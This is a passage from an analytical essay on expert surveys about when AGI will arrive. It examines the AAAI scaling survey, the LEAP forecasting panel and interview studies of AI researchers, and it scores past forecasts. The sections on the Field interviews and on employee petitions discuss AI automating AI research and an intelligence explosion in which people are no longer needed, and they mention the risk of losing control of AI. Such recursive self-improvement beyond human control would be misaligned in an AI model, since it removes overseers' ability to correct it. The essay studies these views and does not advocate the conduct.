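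This is consistent with ESPAI's median extinction risk of 5%, since a person can accept that estimate and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. But people's greatest worries are poor evidence of what they expect AI to be able to do. One researcher, whose answer the team classed under jobs, feared that AI "may replace white collar jobs entirely", which is close to what the LEAP panel means by AGI.

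## The finding that 76 per cent of researchers doubt scaling

A forecast date for AGI does not show whether the forecaster expects current methods to achieve it. As evidence that experts doubt those methods, sceptics usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to its March 2025 report, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Several news sites took this to mean that most experts think the industry has reached a dead end. The survey shows widespread doubt, but respondents may have doubted different things, and the 76% may be fewer than 200 people.

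### Who answered

Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers to write the report, and they worked on it from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The panel also wanted opinions from the society's wider community, so AAAI's staff prepared and sent out a survey. AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research; 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

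AAAI's introduction does not say how many people received the survey, so outsiders can't calculate a response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues, by contrast, drew their sample at random from a list of 165,226 authors. The introduction also gives no dates for the survey, which matters because the first reasoning systems appeared while the panel was at work. Someone who answered in August 2024 would have known only LLMs that replied without reasoning first, while someone who answered in January 2025 could have read about o3 solving most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

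Respondents also chose which themes to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on public perceptions of AI, and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. The ethics chapter gives no such share, but its percentages include 49.38% and 71.88%, which match 79 and 115 people out of 160, about a third of the 475 respondents. It is unclear how many people answered the questions on AGI. If between 31% and 55% did, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, warns readers to keep this self-selection in mind. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, since people might pick the AGI questions because the subject excites or irritates them.

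The answers on reasoning show more clearly what respondents believed about methods. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, meaning programs that manipulate explicit facts and rules. Anyone who believes that will doubt that bigger neural networks are enough. AAAI's members were working on logic, planning and search long before LLMs existed, so they may well be more sceptical than a sample drawn only from machine-learning conferences. However, an agent that writes programs and runs a proof checker is also using symbolic techniques, and the survey can't show whether respondents would count that towards the 50%.

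### What the question left open

In reporting the result, AAAI quotes only the phrase about scaling and the two answers. It does not divide the 76% between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the difference between those answers could be large. A respondent who chose "unlikely" might not dismiss scaling, and might give it a 30% chance of success.

The result also comes without a deadline for reaching AGI or a definition of the term. A respondent could have meant that scaling will never work, or that it will not work before funding runs out. It is unclear whether respondents saw a definition, and Rossi herself said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that "different people mean different things" by the term. A respondent who thought AGI included physical work, such as plumbing done by robots, had more reason to answer "unlikely" than one who thought only of desk work.

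The meaning of the result also depends on how respondents understood "current AI approaches". If they took it to mean ever-larger LLMs, many proponents could accept the result, since by early 2025 laboratories were already getting much of their progress in other ways. If they took it to mean the whole current toolkit, the result directly contradicts proponents such as Dario Amodei. If they also included what ordinary engineering might add to that toolkit, most respondents were predicting that this too will fall short. The words "scaling up" fit this last reading badly, because a laboratory that adds a new component is doing more than scaling.

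AAAI interprets the answers as suggesting doubts about whether "current machine learning paradigms are sufficient". This goes beyond the question, because a researcher may doubt that a larger version of today's systems would be AGI and still think that the paradigm needs only a modest addition.

A researcher who doubts that scaling alone will produce AGI could still expect AGI very soon. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that scaling alone produces AGI by 2030, and a 60% chance that, if it doesn't, some laboratory finds what else is needed by then. She should answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question, yet her overall chance of AGI by 2030 is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. Demis Hassabis, who still sees technical problems to solve but expects AGI within two to three years, holds a view of this kind. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a forum discussion, describes his confidence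 as baffling, because he names several long-standing research problems and doesn't seem sure that his list is complete. That is a reasonable objection to the 60% estimate, but AAAI's question concerns only the 30% estimate.

### From "unlikely" to "dead end"

Journalists made the finding sound stronger than it was. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed it to a panel of "hundreds" of researchers, which confuses the 24 panellists with the survey respondents. It also reported that, according to 76% of the 475 respondents, scaling "will not be sufficient", which presents a judgement of likelihood as a certainty.

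Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* went further and replaced AAAI's phrase "current AI approaches" with "large language models". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made the same change in its headline but not in its text. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* used the narrow reading, in which the question is about adding computing power and data to current models. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, kept AAAI's phrase in the text, but under a headline that ended "Into a Dead End".

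Replacing "current approaches" with "LLMs" is the less serious of these changes. Scaling up LLMs is one way of scaling up current approaches, so a person who doubts that scaling any current approach will lead to AGI should also doubt that scaling LLMs will. But the new wording suggests that respondents had a better approach in mind, and the 76% figure is not evidence of that.

"Dead end" is a worse distortion because it implies that existing work leads nowhere. If AGI turns out to need an LLM plus some way of learning from experience, scaling up LLMs would be insufficient but still most of the work. Parts of the AAAI report are also more hopeful than the headlines. According to its chapter on embodied AI, there are "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to robots with human-level performance, and researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. Peter Norvig, who contributed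 to the chapter on AGI, co-wrote a 2023 essay arguing that the leading LLMs of the time were already the first examples of AGI. The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until safety mechanisms were in place, while 82% wanted AGI developed by private companies to be under public control. People can answer such questions hypothetically, but these aren't obviously the answers of a community that has given up on AGI.

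The headline is better supported by what one panellist told the press. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, told Live Science that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since GPT-4 and that companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. He also argued that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes from input to output in a fixed number of steps, and that such a circuit has to be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, and still leaves gaps. He says this is why ordinary people can beat Go programs that otherwise play at a superhuman level.

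The Go example is good evidence that great skill can coexist with a blind spot that an amateur can exploit. But a reasoning system feeds each token it writes back in as input, so it can take far more steps than a single pass through the network allows. It can also hand part of a problem to a computer program. Russell's argument therefore applies mainly to LLMs that answer directly. His impression of diminishing returns is now less convincing. Live Science cited GPT-5's absence as a sign of a plateau, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, and progress on software tasks has since sped up.

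Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 79%, or about 135 people, thought perceptions of AI's capabilities didn't match reality. Live Science reported this as 79% of the survey's respondents, though only 36% of them answered it. The question didn't specify whether people overrate or underrate AI, but most respondents probably meant that people overrate it, since 74% of the same group said that hype was driving the direction of research. By contrast, Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that both the public and AI researchers underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags "about a year or two behind the technology".

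### What the panel thought was missing

The 76 per cent figure doesn't show why respondents doubted scaling, but the panel gave some reasons of its own. According to The Decoder's summary, these concern long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory for past events, causal reasoning, and interaction with the physical world.

Planning has improved a great deal since then, if METR's time horizons are a guide. But planning also means changing a plan that isn't working, which the agents in the six-day research projects did badly.

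GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and with robots show progress on causal reasoning and physical interaction too, though mostly in artificial or simulated settings. Work with robots depends on vision, which was already improving in 2025. Khoja and Hiscott compared earlier models to a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to recognise a dog but not to count objects. They judged newer models more capable.

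Notes and longer inputs now partly substitute for a memory of past events. Continual learning, which many sceptics consider the most important item on the list, has advanced least.

### LEAP's seven limitations

The LEAP panel has answered a more detailed question about the same doubts. In August and September 2025 its organisers asked 277 experts to predict what share of the panel's experts would, by the end of 2030, call each of seven things a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. As a reply from the organisers in *Introducing LEAP* explains, they had built the list from the commonest answers when panellists named limitations in their own words. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives these results:

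| Limitation | Median forecast of the share who will call it serious | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment and robotics | 50% | 30–75% |
| Limited ability to generalise | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

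The 55% in the first row is a forecast of how many experts will complain that AI lacks metacognition, which means keeping track of what one does and doesn't know. It is not the probability that AI will lack it. LEAP can easily settle the question by asking its panel again in 2030, without anyone having to agree on what AGI is. The drawback is that opinions depend on expectations. Systems could become much better at admitting ignorance, but experts might still call the remaining lapses serious because they would be relying on the systems for more important work.

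The figure for memory is low and the one for continual learning is high, although sceptics such as Dwarkesh Patel treat them as nearly the same problem. The panellists' written reasons partly explain the difference. They mostly regarded memory as storing and retrieving information, which databases and longer inputs can improve. Continual learning appeared in the same item as metacognition, and many panellists saw no clear route to either. One wrote, "I don't know how to solve this with RL [reinforcement learning]". A roboticist thought that many AI researchers underestimate the difficulty of embodiment, since robots have so little data to learn from.

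In their reasons, panellists also argued about AAAI's question. Those who expected few complaints tended to think that more computing power, parameters and data would improve reasoning, memory and embodiment. Those who expected many often wrote that the limitations were connected and that overcoming them would take "entirely new architectures". Some made the same argument about the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics that include the Riemann hypothesis. The proof found with Claude in November 2026 counts against the argument as applied to those problems. A sceptic can still apply it to reasoning about what one panellist called "the messy open world", where no computer can check the answer.

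One remaining gap is enough to justify answering "unlikely", so 76% of AAAI's respondents can doubt that scaling will work even though no limitation on LEAP's list has a clear expected majority. Suppose a researcher gives each of the seven limitations a 30% chance of surviving further scaling. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that scaling removes all seven is 0.7^7, or about 8%. If the limitations all have the same cause and disappear together, the chance is 70%. So two researchers can agree about each limitation and still give opposite answers on whether scaling will work. Some sceptics on LEAP's panel say the limitations are connected. If they are right, a single breakthrough could remove several at once.

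The forum discussion about Hassabis includes a proposal to use this kind of breakdown to forecast dates. People would estimate separately when AI will achieve continual learning, world models, hierarchical planning and other abilities. Most are expected to then give later dates for AGI, and they probably would, but part of the delay might be an artefact of treating linked problems as independent.

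Some evidence already suggests that experts were too pessimistic about one part of reasoning. They predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

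### What a repeat could show

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* draws on a 2026 survey that asked LEAP's panellists a related question: what would enable or block AGI. Its results can't show how opinion has changed since the AAAI survey, because the questions and respondents were different. The 76% figure describes opinion before most of the progress in reasoning systems and agents, and only a repeat of the survey among AAAI's own community could show whether researchers still think the same.

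Even if a new survey repeated the question word for word, the result would be hard to interpret, because the meaning of "current AI approaches" changes as laboratories adopt new ones. If the share answering "unlikely" fell to 50%, researchers might have come to believe in scaling, or the phrase might have come to include whatever they thought was missing in 2024. A better question would name the methods, such as LLMs trained with reinforcement learning and given tools but no new way of updating their weights. It would also define AGI, set a date, and ask separately how long the missing pieces would take to find.

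## Which experts are asked, and how far they disagree

Expert opinion on AGI depends heavily on which kind of experts are asked. In spring 2026 the LEAP panel forecast whether most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI, as the question defined it, exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and expected it to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. Two months earlier, a group of leaders in AI safety had given 2033 as the date by which AGI was 50% likely. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

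### How LEAP chose its panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 with 339 experts. By job at the time, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. The organisers wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited authors, economists who study technology, and technical staff at AI companies. ESPAI, by contrast, includes only people who publish at AI venues. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer LEAP's questions.

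The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth in a series of regular surveys, or waves, that the organisers plan to run for at least three years. The same people answer each time, so the organisers can tell changes of mind from changes in who answered. Nine months after first asking how much AI would affect society by 2040, they repeated the question, which uses a scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Experts' average expected level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants had moved up by more than one level and 11% had moved down by more than one.

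Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Part of the panellists' pay depends on accuracy, under scoring rules that give them the best expected score when they report what they believe. The best-known such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a panellist believes that an event has a 70% chance, answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30. This works well for questions about next year, but a payment that depends on what happens by 2100 gives panellists little incentive to be accurate.

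Most of the people on LEAP's lists did not take part:

| Field in which LEAP found them | People on the lists | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The organisers also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and 172 people whom other invitees had recommended. The remaining 59 panellists probably came from these two groups. To correct for uneven participation, the organisers gave more weight to under-represented groups, and the main results stayed the same. People's opinions about AI may also have affected whether they joined, and weighting cannot correct for this. The same doubt remains unresolved for ESPAI.

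The low share from industry matters most for the dispute about AGI. Only 20 of the 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP is therefore a poor source on what staff at the leading laboratories expect, though it is a good one on what a broad set of informed people expect.

### Why "AGI by 2050" misreads the result

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on wave 8 of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panel will agree that AGI exists, and then forecast the year, assuming this happens. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

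The 2050 date covers only the futures in which the panel comes to agree before 2100, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" is not an accurate summary. The overall chance by 2050 is 80% times 50%, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the overall chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057.

Even these figures are rough, because the median answer to one question and the median answer to another may come from different people. Here are three invented experts:

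| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, assuming it comes before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median expert's overall chance is 28.5%. With different invented experts, that figure could just as easily be above 40%. LEAP could remove the doubt by multiplying each panellist's two estimates and then taking the median of the results.

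The question is also about when panellists will agree that the milestone has been reached, which might be years after the first system meets the definition. The system must be on sale, so a model that a laboratory keeps to itself would not count. The published results also define the milestone in two ways. In the main text, AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote sets the much harder standard of beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Panellists who had the footnote's version in mind were giving dates for a more distant milestone.

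### What a median hides

A median forecast of 2050 could come from a panel that agrees on 2050 or from one split between 2030 and 2070. Murphy and colleagues therefore divided the variation in LEAP's forecasts into two parts. Across the questions that allowed this division, 51% of the variation was disagreement between experts and 49% was each expert's own uncertainty.

In a hypothetical example, one expert expects AGI around 2035 and another around 2055, each with a standard deviation of ten years, or a variance of 100. Their central dates are each ten years from the average, 2045, so the variance between the experts is also 100. Neither expert considers 2045 the most likely date. If new evidence brought both to the same central date, half of the total variance would remain, and the overall standard deviation would fall only from about 14 years to 10.

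In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. That question is no longer open, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was found with Claude in November 2026. Experts also disagree on LEAP questions that are still open. The top quarter expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expect less than 10%.

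In LEAP's first three waves, the panel's disagreements were mostly not between professions. The organisers compared the four professions with each other on every question where a higher or lower answer implied more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. The results don't support the idea that economists are cautious about AI progress and people in industry are enthusiastic.

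Beliefs about scaling may be part of the explanation. When the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts, 46% expected that only a few actors would still be able to build frontier AI in 2035, 54% expected that dozens would, and few gave an answer in between. CFR suggests that the first group expects scaling laws to hold, which would keep the best systems expensive, while the second expects breakthroughs that make them cheap. This is plausible, but someone could believe in scaling laws and still expect the results to spread through spying or through companies that copy a rival's model.

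### Two disputes over what panellists had said

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called "rapid", "moderate" and "slow". In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. On average, experts gave 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these figures as the chances of the two scenarios.

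The question asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. Experts with different expectations could therefore give the same answer. One who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%. So should one who thinks there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone chooses it, and that otherwise nobody will. After readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress was rapid.

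The institute asked about opinion, as it also did with AI's seven limitations, because the panel can vote later and people can then be paid for how accurately they predicted the vote. But the result is a forecast of opinion. The AGI question in wave 8 also depends on the panel's opinion, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its 80% is an actual probability.

Critics also complained that panellists who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario still had to choose it. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. One critic thought this came close to AGI, while some panellists believed that AI had already reached that level in 2025. People who give different forecasts for 2030 may therefore disagree partly about what AI can do today.

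The other dispute concerns wave 5 and the benchmark ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat those 2024 forecasts by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute's summary in February 2026 called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of them had given an early date because they thought the benchmark was easy to beat. It includes many questions about weather, sport and financial data, on which AI has an advantage. New systems are also tested every two weeks, so one of them may eventually pass by luck.

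The complaint is fair, although the institute's summary did mention that people disputed the achievement's significance. Good Judgment also has a stake, because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its objection applies to AGI too, because a panellist who thinks LEAP's definition is undemanding could give an early date for AGI without expecting it to change much.

### Laboratory researchers and university researchers

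LEAP found no consistent difference between professions, but interviews with AI researchers suggest a divide within their own. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews were about whether AI would take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last, until people are no longer needed.

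Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the premise that AI could repeatedly improve itself, and 20 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how this could happen and how fast. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. One doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, which makes it hard to train a model to have one. Computing power was the most commonly suggested limit across all the groups and came up in 11 interviews.

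Opinions did not split neatly between professors and company researchers. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected gradual change that everyone could observe.

The interviewees gave several explanations for the divide between company and university researchers. Company researchers had watched capabilities grow up close and had seen earlier objections fail. They also discussed AGI openly at work, with their leaders' encouragement. In universities, people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", as one student put it, and decades of broken promises about AI have made scepticism the respectable position. Some interviewees pointed out that firm believers tend to leave universities for company laboratories, which would produce a divide even if nobody changed their mind.

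If people sort themselves by belief in this way, the companies' confidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly reflects whom they attract. The same is true of the doubts among people who don't join them.

Field and colleagues make no claim about how common these opinions are, and their sample could not support one. They invited 182 people, many of whom they found through paper searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion", workshops on self-improving models, or personal contacts. People who had never thought about the subject were unlikely to be invited. One author developed the categories for analysing the interviews alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

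The results can be reconciled with LEAP's. Three quarters of LEAP's industry group worked outside the five leading companies, so a difference between those companies and universities could easily go undetected when LEAP compares "industry" with "computer science". In addition, most of LEAP's early questions were about topics such as electricity use, drug sales and working hours, on which people can agree while disagreeing about an intelligence explosion.

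Academic opinion may have moved since the interviews. Vincent Conitzer, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the idea of recursive self-improvement was always abstract and futuristic "until recently", and that the abilities of current systems now make it seem plausible. He is only one academic, and he also argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for working out what self-improvement would lead to.

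### Employees, safety leaders and officials

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the largest public statement by people inside the AI companies. Its signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The first 1,171 signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the total had passed 1,200 by 29 July, a day after publication.

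The statement doesn't mention AGI or give a date, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that insiders expect AGI soon. Its main factual claim is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and it adds that the effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a dangerous acceleration could honestly sign it. Some of the personal comments make much stronger claims. Zhao wrote that laboratories are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, which would be AGI by most definitions.

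The petition also can't show what share of the companies' employees agree with it. The companies employ many thousands of people who didn't sign, and who may have disagreed, had no opinion, preferred not to sign anything in public, or never seen it. The signatures do establish that many senior technical staff see a real risk of AI progress accelerating out of control.

Researchers' opinions about policy are even weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher might favour this because they think AGI is near, or because they think existing systems already do harm.

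In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed the AI safety leaders attending, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The latest answer was 2045, five years earlier than the median date of LEAP's experts.

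The different definitions don't explain the gap. The safety leaders' definition includes manual work, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier without it. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since it covers every desk occupation and requires a product on the market, but those conditions would have to account for a difference of 17 years or more.

Who attended the summit explains more of the survey's results. People who think AGI is a century away are unlikely to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, and those who worry mainly about current harms are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Critics also objected that the organisers had favoured one school of thought within AI safety. The survey is useful for learning what the movement's leaders believe when they decide how to spend their money and time. It is of little use for estimating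 when AGI will arrive, because people who already expected it soon were more likely to be surveyed.

Some people who neither build AI nor campaign about its dangers also expect AGI soon. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. They may have reached that view independently, but if they took it from the laboratories' public statements, their agreement adds little evidence.

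### Does private knowledge help?

Employees of AI companies can use models that nobody else has seen, so they can make claims that outsiders can't check. For example, Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, quotes an OpenAI employee saying that the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI running them.

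Suppose that a laboratory's internal models are roughly six months ahead of the public ones. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, its staff are using systems that can handle tasks about three times as long as anything outsiders have tried. That helps them judge where AI stands now, but a six-month lead is small when the groups' dates for AGI differ by decades. Most of that difference must come from how people interpret the trend.

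Insiders' private knowledge matters more when it concerns the pace of progress. If AI is already speeding up AI research, insiders with a six-month lead have early evidence on whether progress will accelerate. METR's investigation at Anthropic is the best test so far of whether their reports on this are reliable. METR judged that the company's risk report had understated the acceleration, so the insiders weren't exaggerating on the question that outsiders have been able to check. However, the investigation covered only one company, and doubling the speed of progress is still far from AGI.

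The gap in knowledge between AI companies and outsiders may widen. Of the 20 people whose expectations were clear to Field and colleagues, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for withholding them was that a release would help competitors. If companies do withhold these models, surveys of outsiders will become steadily less informative about the state of the technology.

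### Breadth and a record of accuracy

LEAP's defenders can reply that forecasting AGI requires knowledge of more than AI models. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every desk occupation and sets a limit on cost, and an engineer at OpenAI has no special knowledge of how tax lawyers or hospital administrators spend their days. One laboratory researcher made a similar point to Field and colleagues, admitting that the companies have far less expertise in every field other than AI. A broad panel also reduces the influence of the most vocal people. O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey partly because they thought a few powerful people dominated the public debate.

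A panel drawn from several professions is less exposed to the blind spots of any one of them, but it still lacks information that none of its members has. If the decisive evidence is about how fast AI improves AI, adding more economists does not help much. The professions on LEAP's panel also give such similar answers that combining them changes the medians very little. Including them all is useful mainly because it rules out the possibility that economists or policy specialists are making the panel's forecast dates late.

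Superforecasters, unlike other experts, have a record of accurate forecasts. Most of LEAP's earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, and researchers found that such people stayed accurate in later years. The tournament's questions typically had answers within months. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about technology 25 years ahead, and it is unclear how well skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. LEAP includes both kinds of question, so it should eventually show whether the people who best forecast the next year or two also share a view about AGI.

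Superforecasters seem more willing than the experts to change their minds. In LEAP's first waves, they expected slightly less progress than the experts. When the panel returned to the question about AI's effect on society, the superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 levels, almost twice the experts' 0.20, and their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. They may have responded sensibly to the evidence, or they may have overreacted to a remarkable year.

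### Money and reputation

Employees of the leading laboratories often own shares in them, and the laboratories need investors to believe that something enormous is coming. The founder of a start-up told Field and colleagues that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Sceptics have interests as well. Investors backed Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, on the premise that the leading laboratories are building the wrong kind of system. If agents based on LLMs reach AGI in 2028, much of that investment will look like a mistake. A professor whose reputation rests on criticising deep learning has no shares to lose, but would find it painful to be wrong. Interviewees in universities also mentioned the fear of losing funding if they took an intelligence explosion seriously.

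Funding could also bias surveys of expert opinion. LEAP's funders include Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. But LEAP's median dates are much later than those of most people working to reduce those risks, so there is little sign that the money influenced the answers.

A speaker's interest in a claim reduces how much a listener learns from hearing it, though it doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose a chief executive would have a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it were true, and a 60% chance if it were not. A listener who thought it 50% likely that AGI is near should move only to 60% after hearing the announcement. If a researcher with something to lose by saying the same thing would have a 30% chance of saying it if it were true and a 5% chance if it were not, the listener should move from 50% to about 86%.

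Statements that go against the speaker's own interests are therefore worth looking for. The employees' request for ways to slow AI research is a mixed case. A slowdown would cost their employers money, but the signatories ask for tools that would restrain every company at once, so no employer would fall behind a rival. Warning that one's product may transform the world is also good advertising. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating doctoral research is a better example because, by the professor's own account, academics who don't criticise look as though they don't know enough.

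Experts' beliefs can also predate the financial interests that seem to explain them. LeCun published his case for a different architecture in 2022, years before he had a company to promote. Many laboratory researchers took their jobs because they already expected AGI. These people do, however, now have a financial reason not to change their minds.

### Reporting disagreement without a number

More than a hundred experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Instead of a joint forecast, the report gives three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030: it could slow, for example because data or energy runs short; continue at the present rate; or accelerate dramatically, for example because AI speeds up AI research. Where experts disagree about a risk, such as people losing control of AI, the report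 describes the range of opinion and the reasons for it without judging who is right.

This avoids the worst mistakes in reporting surveys, because it gives no single date to put in a headline and doesn't hide minority views in a median. A government that has to prepare for several futures may find it more useful than "2050". The drawback is that "plausible" could mean 5% or 60%, so a minister who thinks an acceleration is a remote possibility and one who thinks it is likely can both cite the same page. The forecasts of LEAP's panellists can be checked against events, but hardly anything that happens before 2030 could prove the report's three possibilities wrong.

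## How the forecasts of each side have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the date passes, but people on both sides have also predicted what AI would do within a year or two. Most of the recent numerical predictions underestimated how fast AI would improve, including several by people who expect AGI soon. The best-known promises by heads of AI companies overestimated it.

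### Predictions with numbers and dates

The table draws mainly on three sets of forecasts. LEAP's panel has been predicting benchmark scores since 2025. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a member of that panel and a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared its forecasts and others with what had happened. The website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people in early 2025 about that year's events, and Epoch AI reviewed how they did.

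FrontierMath contains hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro contains hard programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix bugs in real software. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054 | A mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | 28 years too slow |
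| AI Digest's forecasters, early 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Right |
| AI Digest's forecasters, early 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
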